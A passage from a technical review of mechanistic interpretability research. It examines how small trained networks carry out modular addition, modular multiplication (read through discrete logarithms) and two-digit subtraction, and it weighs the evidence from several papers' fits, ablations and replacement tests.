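z = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 · cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The same grid can be written as a sum of a function of a and a function of b, or as a product of a function of a + b and a function of a − b. The additive part in a and b explains 100% of the grid's variance, so the product form is not evidence that the network multiplied anything.

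The "pizza" account, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the product form. Yip and colleagues set it out for transformers whose attention is fixed at ½. The embedding places a and b on a circle, and attention averages the two points to give their midpoint. The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2 or the opposite direction, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre, so colouring the disc by sum produces slices.

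Two pairs with the same sum can still end up on opposite sides of the centre. The feedforward layer solves this by doubling the angle, since two directions half a turn apart become the same direction when doubled. The score for answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues named the 113 network's algorithm the "clock". The clock account has the same second factor but lacks the first.

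The extra factor is a weakness because it is nearly zero when a and b are about half a turn apart on the circle. The frequency then provides almost no information about the answer. Yip and colleagues' main network adds modulo 59 with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If a and b differ by 27, frequency 12 is at 3% of full strength, but frequencies 18, 21 and 22 are at 73%, 34% and 98%, so the network can still answer. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network compensate for weak ones, as well as separate neighbouring answers.

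### Adding up neurons as an integral

Zhong and colleagues established the doubling of the angle by running every input, but this doesn't show how a layer of ReLUs produces it. Yip and colleagues supplied an explanation. In their main network, one frequency explains more than 96% of the pre-activation's variance for most neurons, and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights. A neuron with input phase φ has an output phase of almost exactly 2φ, which is Gromov's rule γ = α + β with α = β. Within each frequency, the phases spread around the whole circle.

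The argument runs as follows for the neurons of one frequency.

1. Take out the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which is the same for all of them. A positive factor passes through ReLU unchanged. If the factor is negative, its minus sign stays inside and shifts every phase by half a turn, which makes no difference to the total because the phases cover the circle.
2. Write s for w(a + b)/2. Neuron i then contributes ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(wc + 2φᵢ), multiplied by a weight.
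3. Treat this contribution as the area of a rectangle. The weight is its width, and the rest is the height of a curve at the point φᵢ.
4. Because the phases cover the circle, the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve, which is an integral over φ from −π to π.
5. Substitute θ = s + φ. The ReLU removes half of the range, the part with a sine cancels by symmetry, and the integral becomes

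cos(w(a + b − c)) · ∫ cos(θ) · cos(2θ) dθ, with θ from −π/2 to π/2

The remaining integral is ⅔, so the neurons' total is close to ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c)) times the factor from step 1.

With five neurons at phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and a = b = c = 0, the activations are 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31, and the output weights are 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. The products add up to 0.50, and multiplying by the rectangle width 2π/5 gives 0.628, which is 6% below ⅔. Trained networks have many more neurons per frequency, but their phases are less evenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly scattered phases would have about the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, so training has spread the phases around the circle without arranging them in a regular pattern.

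The integral also gives an error bound without a sweep. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from φᵢ the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these errors over all rectangles gives a bound that depends on the phases and widths but not on a, b or c. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. Computing the bound takes one pass over the neurons, whereas a sweep runs all 3,481 input pairs through them.

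For the four frequencies, the bounds are between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The researchers ran every case and found actual errors between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% is informative because guessing that the neurons contribute nothing would give an error of 100%. But these bounds are more than ten times larger than the actual errors, and they cover only the integral, not the complete logits. They confirm the mechanism but don't prove that the network answers any particular pair correctly.

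Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Of the 358 frequencies across those 100 networks, 82% had measured integration errors that were all below 0.1, compared with an average of 0.85 for the integral itself. The mechanism is therefore common but not universal, even among networks with identical architecture and training.

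### Doubled frequencies and false peaks

Yip and colleagues compared the two formulas with the logits of a network that was supposed to follow the pizza formula. The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance, while the clock formula explained 98%. They traced the discrepancy to small secondary waves in the pre-activations. About 84% of neurons have a secondary wave at twice their main frequency, with a phase equal to twice the main phase plus half a turn. Neurons of frequency 12 have one at 24, and those of frequency 22 have one at 15, which is equivalent to 44 modulo 59.

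This doubled wave passes through the linear half of ReLU, the z/2 in ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and adds a term to the logits. The strength of each frequency then becomes roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − D · cos(w(a − b))

for some positive D. When a and b are half a turn apart, the first term vanishes, but cos(w(a − b)) is −1 and the second term contributes +D. A value of D near 0.37 would produce fits close to both of the observed ones. The strength would then vary only between about 0.37 and 0.71, instead of between 0 and 1. When the researchers kept only the |z|/2 half of ReLU, the ranking reversed, with 99% for the pizza formula and 85% for the clock. The network therefore combines a pizza mechanism with a correction that makes its output look like a clock's.

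He and colleagues describe the same weakness in a different form. They study two-layer networks with squared activations, where each neuron's score for answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 · cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the same for all neurons of a given frequency, while the other two cancel when the phases balance. He and colleagues call this majority voting. With a squaring activation, three neurons with phases 120° apart are enough to cancel those terms exactly. ReLU produces additional harmonics, so even approximate cancellation requires more neurons.

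The factor in a − b survives the vote. He and colleagues prove that if the network uses every frequency equally, this factor produces false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. The reason is one more application of the product identity:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ · cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ · cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ · cos(w(2b − c))

"Weak when a and b are half a turn apart" and "distracted by 2a and 2b" therefore describe the same defect. The identity also shows what the doubled frequencies do. Their term, −D · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), equals −D/2 times the sum of two waves that peak at 2a and 2b, so it lowers the scores of those wrong answers. The term is a function of a and c plus a function of b and c. Such a sum cannot solve modular addition by itself, but here it removes an error left by the nonlinear part.

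He and colleagues also replaced the activation function of a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z², but fell to about 4%, which is chance for their modulus of 23, with z or z³. This supports the view that a network's answers depend mainly on the |z|/2 half, and that it can sharpen or lose the correction from the linear half without changing them.

### Equal phases or separate phases

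Gromov's hand-built network does not have the false peaks. Its unwanted wave at 2a has phase 2α, and subtracting the output weight's phase, α + β, leaves α − β. If α and β are independent, the wave averages out across neurons. If they are equal, the remaining phase is zero for every neuron, so the peak survives. Whether a network has separate phases for a and b is therefore a real property of the network that affects its logits.

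In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) used this property to compare architectures. They prove that if the two phases are equal, the pre-activations of all the simple neurons at one frequency depend on just two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). The input pairs then fill a disc, as the pizza account requires. If the phases are independent, the pre-activations depend on all four of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Simple neurons cannot produce the shape that the clock account requires, a circle on which each pair sits at the angle w(a + b).

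They trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 59 in four designs: constant attention, learned attention, and two without attention, one that added the embeddings and one that concatenated them. The main text gives 703 networks in total, but an appendix gives 703 per design. In the two attention designs and the one that added embeddings, most neurons responded most strongly near a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. In the design that concatenated embeddings, the peaks were widely spread. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, constant and learned attention differed by 0.02, while each differed from the design that added embeddings by about 0.1.

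The most direct evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples, one of the clock and one of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues swept both over all input pairs and looked at the pre-activations of one frequency in each. Both networks produced a filled disc, with two directions holding more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

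The disc is good evidence about those two networks. The survey of peak positions is weaker evidence because it infers each neuron's phases by assuming the neuron is simple, which already rules out the clock. A direct survey would report the interaction share of every neuron's pre-activation grid.

### How training selects one wave

Gromov's weights show that single-frequency neurons can add, but not why gradient descent finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives an answer for the start of training, when all the weights are small. For each frequency, a neuron has three wave components: one in its weights for a, one in its weights for b and one in its output weights. Call these u, v and o, each a complex number that holds a height and a phase. To a good approximation,

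rate of change of u = C · o · v̄ − λ · u

where v̄ is v with its phase reversed, C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v and o. The frequencies do not affect one another, and each component grows in proportion to the product of the other two. Such growth is slow at first and then explosive, so the frequency with the best start becomes large while the rest are still small. Its phases meanwhile turn until α + β − γ is zero, which is Gromov's rule. Weight decay shrinks any neuron in which no frequency takes off soon enough.

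He et al. reach a similar conclusion and compare the process to a lottery. Within each neuron, the winning frequency tends to be the one that starts with large components and little phase mismatch. The derivation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* assumes an activation function that curves smoothly at zero, which ReLU does not. The paper's main experiments use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The derivation also covers only early training, so it does not determine the final shape of the waves.

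### Cosines or square waves

A neuron's input weights can also follow a nearly square wave instead of a cosine. Swaroop trained one-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97, with separate input weights for the two numbers. The weights stayed near one high value or one low value, with intermediate values only where they changed sign. This pattern appeared across 15 random starts, but not with GELU, SiLU, tanh or squaring in place of ReLU.

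With perfect square waves, the pre-activation has only three levels, and ReLU removes all but the highest. The neuron is therefore on exactly when a is in one set of bands and b is in another. Its heatmap shows rectangular blocks where a cosine neuron's would show rounded hills. The additive part explains about 67% of the variance in such a grid.

Real weights fall between a cosine and a square wave. In an ideal square wave, the component at three times the main frequency has 0.33 of the main component's amplitude, and the component at five times has 0.20. In Swaroop's widest networks, these ratios reached 0.22 and 0.07. A cosine is therefore still a good approximation to the weights, but not the best available description.

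To see whether the difference mattered, Swaroop kept each neuron's main frequency and phases, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the network from ideal waves:

| Trained network | Original accuracy | Cosine input weights | Square input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| Correct labels, just after memorising | 0% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| 30% of labels wrong, end of training | 0.4% | 94.3% | 95.8% |

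Both rebuilt versions use cosines for the output weights, and the accuracies are measured on pairs held out of training. For fully trained networks, the choice of wave makes no practical difference. In the other two rows, square waves do slightly better, but almost all of the recovery comes from the frequencies and phases that both versions share. Swaroop found the square waves by plotting the weights, and a replacement test on accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

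Tanh networks also learned the task, but their output phases equalled either α + β or half a turn more, and the rebuilt networks had 0.8% accuracy. This is probably because negating the input to tanh negates its output, as with z³, so tanh has no counterpart to |z|/2 unless a bias shifts it. The sign of a neuron's bias would then determine whether its output phase includes the extra half turn. Swaroop's rebuilt networks set all biases to zero, which would explain why they failed.

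### Notation or network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast the nine-term fits from the 113 study, which contain products of waves, with the simple neuron, which does not. But the nine-term fits describe activations, after ReLU, while the simple neuron describes pre-activations. A neuron can satisfy both formulas, so no experiment is needed to choose between them. The simple formula is shorter and explains how the grid arises, while the nine-term formula separates out the sum wave that the logits depend on.

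McCracken and colleagues' larger claim is that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. This, too, is mostly a change of description. In their version, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together once the number line is suitably reordered, and several frequencies together single out one answer. Their proof applies to any ReLU neuron with a single-frequency wave, so finding such sets adds no evidence beyond the wave fit. The description does lead to a useful prediction, that the number of frequencies should grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers confirmed this for moduli from below 10 up to several thousand.

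Terminology also causes some of the trouble. Yip and colleagues give constant attention an "attention rate" of 1, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give it a rate of 0. Yip and colleagues use "clock" for logits that don't depend on a − b, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use it for a sum of angles that is already complete when attention finishes. Yip and colleagues' main network is close to a clock judged by its logits, but it cannot be one judged by its pre-activations, because its attention is constant.

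One disagreement is about the network itself, namely whether learned attention multiplies waves before they reach the neurons. The published clock network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined shows almost no sign of this multiplication, but in the 113 network, attention appears to supply products at two of the five key frequencies. The two networks differ in modulus and training, so both findings could be correct. A sweep of the 113 network's pre-activations would settle the question for that network.

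## Modular multiplication: a pattern hidden by the order of the axes

A one-layer transformer can learn to add or multiply modulo a prime, but its grids look much messier for multiplication. When the operands are in numerical order, the heatmaps resemble noise and the embedding's spectrum spreads over every frequency. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found this spread in networks that multiply modulo 97 and described multiplication as using all frequencies. Later researchers reordered the operands and found only a handful of frequencies, much as in networks that add.

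### Turning multiplication into addition

The new order comes from the powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 pass through all six nonzero numbers before they repeat:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

A number with this property is a generator, and the exponent that produces a given number is that number's discrete logarithm. As with ordinary logarithms, multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, except that the exponents wrap around at 6 because 3⁶ is 1 again. For example, the discrete logarithms of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5. They add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so 4 times 5 is 3³, which is 6 modulo 7.

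Listing the operands by logarithm turns the multiplication table into an addition table:

| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the left. The same reordering makes any wave in the logarithm look regular. For a from 1 to 6, cos(2π · log(a)/6) takes the values 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which look erratic. In logarithmic order they become 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is one smooth cycle.

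Every prime has a generator, and most have several. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) prove in *Emergence in non-neural models* that a table with constant diagonals when ordered by one generator also has them when ordered by any other. Switching generators only renumbers the frequencies.

No power of a generator is zero, so zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment. With modulus 113, 225 of the 12,769 pairs contain a zero, and the product of each of these pairs is 0.

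### Why every frequency appears

A classical result in number theory explains the dense spectrum. If the cosine and sine of one frequency in the logarithm are set to 0 at the number zero and Fourier-transformed in numerical order, their combined energy is the same at every numerical frequency. Modulo 7, each of the three frequencies gets a third of the energy, and modulo 113, each of the 56 gets 1.8%. A network that used a single wave in the logarithm would therefore appear to use every numerical frequency equally.

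Furuta and colleagues also found that cosines outweighed sines, both in the embedding and in the map from neurons to logits. They don't explain this bias, but the logarithm may explain it. Cosines keep their value when a changes to −a, whereas sines change sign. Changing a to −a adds (p − 1)/2 to its logarithm, which shifts a wave of frequency k by k half turns. Waves of even frequency therefore consist only of numerical cosines, and waves of odd frequency only of sines. The bias suggests that these networks rely mostly on even frequencies in the logarithm.

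Zero's embedding could add to the bias towards cosines. An unusual embedding for one number appears as a spike in the table, and a spike at zero contains every cosine equally and no sines. But zero's embedding would have to be nearly ten times as long as each of the other 96 to match their combined energy. Either explanation fits Furuta and colleagues' finding that networks trained on ab + a + b also use sines, because that expression equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which moves the centre of symmetry from 0 to −1.

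### The Discrete-Log Clock

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) compares the two orders directly. Nguyen trained a network with the same architecture and settings as the 113 network to multiply modulo 113. He left out zero, which reduced the sweep to 12,544 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. The network memorised its training pairs by about step 500, began to generalise between steps 9,000 and 14,000, and reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

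He then analysed the embedding table and the neurons' activations in numerical order and by logarithm, with 3 as the generator:

| Measure | Numerical order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's spectrum (0 is even, 1 is most concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Inverse participation ratio, roughly the number of frequencies in use | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times the median size | 0 | 4 |
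| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

In logarithmic order, the neurons' heatmaps also show diagonal stripes, as expected for waves in log(a) + log(b). Both columns describe the same activations. The improvement is not overfitting, because the only adjustable part of the logarithm is its generator. The 112 operands can be ordered in about 10¹⁸² ways, but only 48 of those orders come from generators, and all 48 give equivalent results.

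The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, marking whether a number is a square modulo 113. The logarithms of c and 113 − c differ by 56, so even frequencies give both answers the same score, and only frequency 47 can separate them. Without frequency 47, the network should therefore confuse each answer with its negative.

Nguyen reports no such ablation and no replacement test, so his evidence that the network applies the angle-addition algorithm to logarithms is correlational. A replacement test would be easy to run, since it only requires substituting log(a) and log(b) for a and b in the nine-term formula from the addition study. The data also don't fully support the word "clock", since he swept only activations, which can't show whether attention multiplies the waves.

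Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. When he trained networks from different random starts at modulus 113, about 80% showed the pattern. His claim that the mechanism is universal is too strong, because the rest lacked the pattern and he doesn't describe what they learned instead.

### Earlier evidence for the logarithm

Doshi, He and colleagues reordered weights by logarithm in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), two years before Nguyen did. Nguyen says that they and Furuta and colleagues missed the pattern because both groups used the ordinary Fourier transform in numerical order, but this is true only of Furuta and colleagues. Doshi and colleagues began with a network written by hand, which is Gromov's with log(a), log(b) and log(c) in place of a, b and c, and with waves that repeat after p − 1 steps instead of p. They added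 one neuron to handle zero, which responds only when an operand is zero and raises only the logit of answer 0. They prove that this network multiplies correctly when it has enough neurons.

They also trained a network of 500 squaring neurons to multiply modulo 97. After they removed zero and reordered the weights by logarithm, the individual neurons' weights were periodic. The hand-built network uses every frequency in the logarithm, but each neuron has only one. Nguyen extends the finding to a transformer with ReLU neurons and sweeps its activations.

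Mallinar and colleagues trained two quite different models, a squaring network and a kernel method with no neurons, to multiply modulo 61. When they reordered each model's learned features, a patternless matrix became striped. They then built this structure into the inputs by mixing the input numbers with a random matrix that has constant diagonals in logarithmic order. Networks given these inputs and 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the training data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Logarithmic structure makes the task easier to learn, but this doesn't prove that an ordinary trained network depends on it.

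The best evidence from an intervention comes from Furuta and colleagues, who took a transformer that had learned addition, froze its attention and feedforward layers, and trained only a new embedding and unembedding on multiplication. It learned to multiply, and with little training data it learned faster than a network trained from scratch. The reverse transfer, from multiplication to addition, also worked. The logarithm account predicts this, because the embedding can store logarithms as a lookup table and the frozen layers can add the angles.

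Freezing the addition network's embedding instead prevented the network from learning multiplication, even with 90% of the pairs for training, but freezing a random embedding did not. This difference makes sense if the addition embedding keeps only a few numerical frequencies. If it kept five of the 48, for example, weighted sums of its entries could recover only about a tenth of the energy of a wave in the logarithm. Weighted sums of a random embedding's 128 dimensions can produce any function defined on the 97 numbers.

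Furuta and colleagues' measurements are therefore still valid, as is their conclusion that multiplication needs its own embedding, but the dense spectrum isn't evidence that multiplication works differently inside the network. They never claimed to have found the algorithm, and they suggested that addition and multiplication might share one.

### Finding the order without knowing the algorithm

The numerical grid contains the same information as the reordered grid, but the analyst can describe it with a short formula only by using the logarithm. Without the logarithm, even a single wave has to be written as a table of 112 values. Mallinar and colleagues call the reordering "far from obvious a priori" and suspect that other tasks have hidden structure for which no comparable mathematics is available. *A Toy Model of Universality* had already pointed out in 2023 that Fourier transforms are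 specific to modular addition.

An analyst can start with measurements that don't depend on the order of values along each axis. Two of these are a grid's additive share and its rank, which is the smallest number of products f(a) · g(b) that add up to the grid. A neuron that follows the nine-term formula has a rank of at most three, even when its heatmap looks like noise. In Nguyen's network, the embedding table has an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112, so an analyst can detect its simplicity before thinking of logarithms.

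The analyst can then recover the order from the data. Singular value decomposition finds the functions f(a) that build a neuron's grid. For a nine-term neuron, these are mixtures of a constant, a cosine and a sine. If the analyst removes the constant and plots the two remaining functions against each other, the operands fall on a circle. When the neuron's frequency shares no factor above 1 with 112, their order around the circle is their order by logarithm. In Nguyen's network, only frequency 47 meets this condition. Neurons of frequency 8 would place the 112 numbers at 14 points, eight to a point. Neighbours on the full circle are only 3.2° apart and real neurons are noisy, so the analyst would probably have to average over many neurons.

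Sorting the rows and columns can make almost any single grid look smoother, so an order found this way needs an independent check. One check is to derive the order from a few neurons and test whether it also simplifies the grids of the others.

Gromov showed that exact weights exist for any task of the form F(f(a) + g(b)) modulo p. Multiplication of nonzero numbers likewise becomes a sum when f and g are logarithms. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on several polynomials modulo 97. On (4a + b²)³, which has this form, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 100%. Adding the term ab reduced it to 2.27%. So when a network generalises, it is worth looking for coordinates in which the task is a sum.

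Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that, under certain conditions, one can recover the structure of an unknown group (a set of reversible operations) from a network's weights. Their theorem applies to networks whose output stays nearly the same under those operations, so it doesn't directly cover a multiplication network, whose answer changes with its operands.

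For composite moduli, no single order of the axes is enough. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplying by 3 loses information that adding logarithms would keep. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* studies modulus 165, including zero, by sorting the numbers into eight classes according to their greatest common divisor with 165. The largest class has 80 members and needs three coordinates, which wrap around after 2, 4 and 10 steps. In these coordinates, eight of 79 frequencies explain 97.0% of the variation in that class's embeddings. Formulas built from the key frequencies explain 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class, and fit the largest class worst. The researchers took the classes and coordinates from algebra rather than from the activations, and they describe their evidence as only correlational.

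## Two-digit subtraction: comparing two numbers and finding their difference

In ordinary subtraction, unlike the modular tasks, the numbers don't wrap around and the answer can be negative. Anders (2023) trained a small transformer to subtract and analyzed it in *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the difference?* and a companion post three days earlier. The posts are an individual researcher's toy study of one trained network, and he is about 85% confident in the algorithm he describes.

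The network has one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Its input is "a − b =", where a and b are integers from 0 to 99 and take one token each. For 10 − 33, it should output "−" and then 23. It predicts the sign at the "=" token and the number at the sign token, so a sweep over all 10,000 pairs produces two grids for each neuron.

### A slope and a threshold

Anders began with the logits for the two signs. When a is larger than b, the plus logit stays near 20 and the minus logit near 0. When b is larger, the plus logit falls linearly as the gap grows, and the minus logit rises by about the same amount.

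Many neurons follow the same straight line before ReLU. Anders fitted each neuron's pre-activation at "=" with

z = c₁ · (a − b) + c₂

For neuron 17, c₁ is −0.024 and c₂ is 0.126. The pre-activation is −0.83 for 60 − 20, 0.13 for 40 − 40 and 1.09 for 20 − 60. ReLU sets the first to zero and leaves the other two unchanged, so the activation is zero on one side of the grid and rises steadily towards the corner where b is much larger than a. The output weights of neurons like this one mostly raise the minus logit and lower the plus logit.

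He counted a neuron as important for the sign if the size of c₁ exceeded 0.001, which 270 of the 512 did, and tested the formula in three ways:

| Intervention at "=" | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 sloped neurons to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.5% |
| Replace all 512 pre-activations with their linear fits | 0.080 | 97.9% |

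The last row is the best evidence for the formula. Two coefficients per neuron reproduce the sign on all but about 60 of the pairs that the network gets right, even though the fit discards the waves in many neurons' responses. The threshold of 0.001 is lenient, since neuron 17's slope is 24 times as steep. Zeroing the other 242 neurons shows that the threshold excluded nothing important, but some of the 270 it kept may also be unnecessary.

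Ablation drops the score to 12.7%, far below what the network would get by always giving the same sign. Always answering plus would score 50.5%, because a is at least as large as b in 5,050 of the 10,000 pairs, and always answering minus would score 49.5%. The ablated network must therefore be favouring the wrong sign or producing something other than a sign. Setting a neuron to zero removes its average output as well as its slope, so the drop can't be attributed to the slope alone. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would have isolated the slope.

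ReLU bends the neuron's response, but not necessarily at a = b. Neuron 17 switches on once a − b drops to 5, and this early start probably helps the network place the boundary. In Anders's summary of the algorithm, the logits start to move only when b exceeds a. At his baseline values, 18.6 for plus and 6.21 for minus, each logit would then have to move by 6.2 before the sign flipped. To flip it at b = a + 1, they would have to move that far in one step, and at that slope the plus logit would fall by more than 600 across the whole grid. If the neurons switch on a few steps earlier, a much gentler slope is enough.

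Choosing the sign doesn't require ReLU. The score b − a − ½ for minus over plus is positive exactly when b is larger, and it is the sum of a function of a and a function of b. On a large grid, a ReLU ramp that is flat on one side of the diagonal is about 80% additive and 20% interaction. These shares are nearly the same as for the modular neuron in the 5 by 5 example, but only modular addition requires the interaction.

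### Plus as the default

Anders also tested the constant parts of the network alone by setting the embeddings of a and b to zero, which left the position vectors, the bias terms and the fixed tokens. Accuracy fell to 50.5%, the score the network would get by always answering plus, and the loss rose about a hundredfold. The plus logit was 18.6 and the minus logit was 6.21.

He interprets this as the network hedging by picking the slightly more common sign when it has no information about the numbers, but the logits don't support that. A logit gap of 12.4 gives the minus sign a probability of about 4 in a million, while hedging would put it near one half and keep the loss at 0.69. Being this confident and wrong on 49.5% of the pairs gives an average loss of about 6.1, which roughly matches the hundredfold rise he measured.

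A better explanation is that the comparison needs the constants to push towards plus when the sloped neurons, which mostly push towards minus, are off. A network with minus as its constant and neurons that switch on when a is larger would work just as well. We can't tell this from the constants alone, because blank numbers never occur in training, so the network has no trained response to them.

Much larger models also tend to give positive answers. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained language models and found that when a was smaller than b, most of them often gave the right magnitude but left out the minus sign. OLMo-2-32B answered 14% of these problems correctly, or 97% if the sign was ignored. Instruction tuning raised its accuracy with the sign included to 88%. In three of the models, a linear classifier could predict the sign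 from the final layer's activations with at least 99% accuracy. But "a is smaller than b" is a linear condition, so such a classifier can succeed whenever the activations represent both numbers linearly, even if the model hasn't compared them.

### One head at a time

To trace the slopes back to the input, Anders computed each head's contribution to each neuron from the weights alone, as Balcells did for modular addition. This gives a curve of 100 values for each pair of head and neuron. Each value is the contribution the head would make if it gave all its attention to one number from 0 to 99.

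For neuron 17, the curves for heads 0 and 1 slope in one direction, and those for heads 2 and 3 have the same slope in the opposite direction. A straight line explains 68%, 97%, 89% and 53% of the variance in the curves for heads 0 to 3, respectively. Most of the remaining variance is fast oscillation in heads 0 and 3. For neuron 22, a straight line explains less than 5% of the variance in every head. Anders later found a subtle bug in this calculation and corrected it for the second post, so these percentages are less reliable than the ablation results.

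Each curve involves only one number, so the comparison appears only when the attention weights are taken into account. At "=", head 1 always attends to b and head 2 always attends to a. Head 0 gives about 0.6 of its attention to b and 0.1 to a, and head 3 does the reverse. The heads with one slope therefore mostly read b and those with the opposite slope mostly read a, so their outputs sum to a multiple of b − a.

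Weighting also changes how linear the response looks. Suppose the four slopes are equal in size, the oscillations are unrelated to one another, and heads 0 and 3 count for 0.6 each. A line then explains about 89% of neuron 17's pre-activation but only 53% of head 3's curve. A researcher who looked only at head 3 would probably conclude that about half of neuron 17's response is oscillation.

### The larger number minus the smaller

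After a plus sign, head 3 attends to a and head 0 to b, and after a minus sign they swap. Head 3 therefore always attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller, while heads 1 and 2 spread their attention fairly evenly. Anders replaced these attention patterns with idealised ones, in which heads 0 and 3 give all their attention to one number and heads 1 and 2 give none. The loss fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

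Prompts with the correct sign can't show what causes the swap. Anders writes the attention as a function of the sign token, but the sign in these prompts is minus exactly when b is larger, so the heads could just as well be comparing the numbers again. Running every pair again with the wrong sign would distinguish these explanations. If the heads follow the sign, they would read the numbers in the wrong order.

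The swap also gives neuron 17 a different function at each position, so a description of the neuron is incomplete without the position. The curves from each head stay the same because they depend only on the weights, but the attention changes. At "=", the neuron responds when b is well above a. At the sign token, head 0's upward slope applies to the smaller number and head 3's downward slope to the larger, so the pre-activation is highest when the two numbers are close. This agrees with the second post, where neuron 17 acts on the logits when a and b are similar and both small.

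For pairs with a ≥ b, Anders fitted the pre-activations at the sign token with a line plus two waves:

z = m · (a − b) + c + A₁ · cos(ωa + φ₁) + A₂ · cos(ωb + φ₂)

Each neuron has one main frequency of about 33, 39 or 48 cycles over the 100 numbers. For pairs with b > a, he copied the value from the mirrored pair, so 10 − 33 gets the value for 33 − 10. Replacing every pre-activation with this formula raised the loss only to 0.0222 and lowered accuracy from 99.94% to 99.92%, or two more errors in 10,000.

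This test is stronger than most because he fitted the formula on only a quarter of the grid, the pairs with a from 50 to 99 and b from 0 to 49. The other 7,500 values are predictions for unseen inputs, which a fit to a complete sweep lacks. Of these, 2,550 are extrapolated on the same side of the diagonal and 4,950 are mirrored across it.

The mirroring matters as much as the waves. On a large grid, a function of a plus a function of b can explain only 20% of the variance in the distance |a − b|. The other 80% comes from interaction between a and b, which attention creates before any neuron applies ReLU. If the axes are instead the larger and the smaller number, the same response has a shorter formula, a function of one plus a function of the other, much as taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

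### Blurred frequencies

Anders also fitted the curves of single heads. The curves of heads 0 and 3 had peaks at the same three frequencies, but many peaks spilled into neighbouring frequencies, so he added terms for those. The resulting formula has 17 coefficients for each curve of 100 values and explains at least about 97% of the total variance, though only 90% for the messiest neuron he shows. Using these fits with the idealised attention gave a loss of 0.0341 and an accuracy of 99.68%. Without the neighbouring frequencies, the loss rose more than tenfold.

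The spill may occur because the numbers don't wrap around here, so a wave need not make a whole number of turns over the range. A wave that made 39.3 turns over the 100 numbers would put about 74% of its power at frequency 39, 14% at 40 and 4% at 38. The power would fall off roughly with the square of the distance from 39.3, as Anders observed for the messiest neuron. Letting the fit choose fractional frequencies would test this explanation.

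One neuron's curve also swells and fades. Its main frequency is 48, and a pure wave of that frequency looks the same when plotted only at whole numbers. The plotted values nearly alternate between high and low, and the alternation fades out every 25 numbers. This pattern therefore doesn't have to mean that the neuron mixes two waves.

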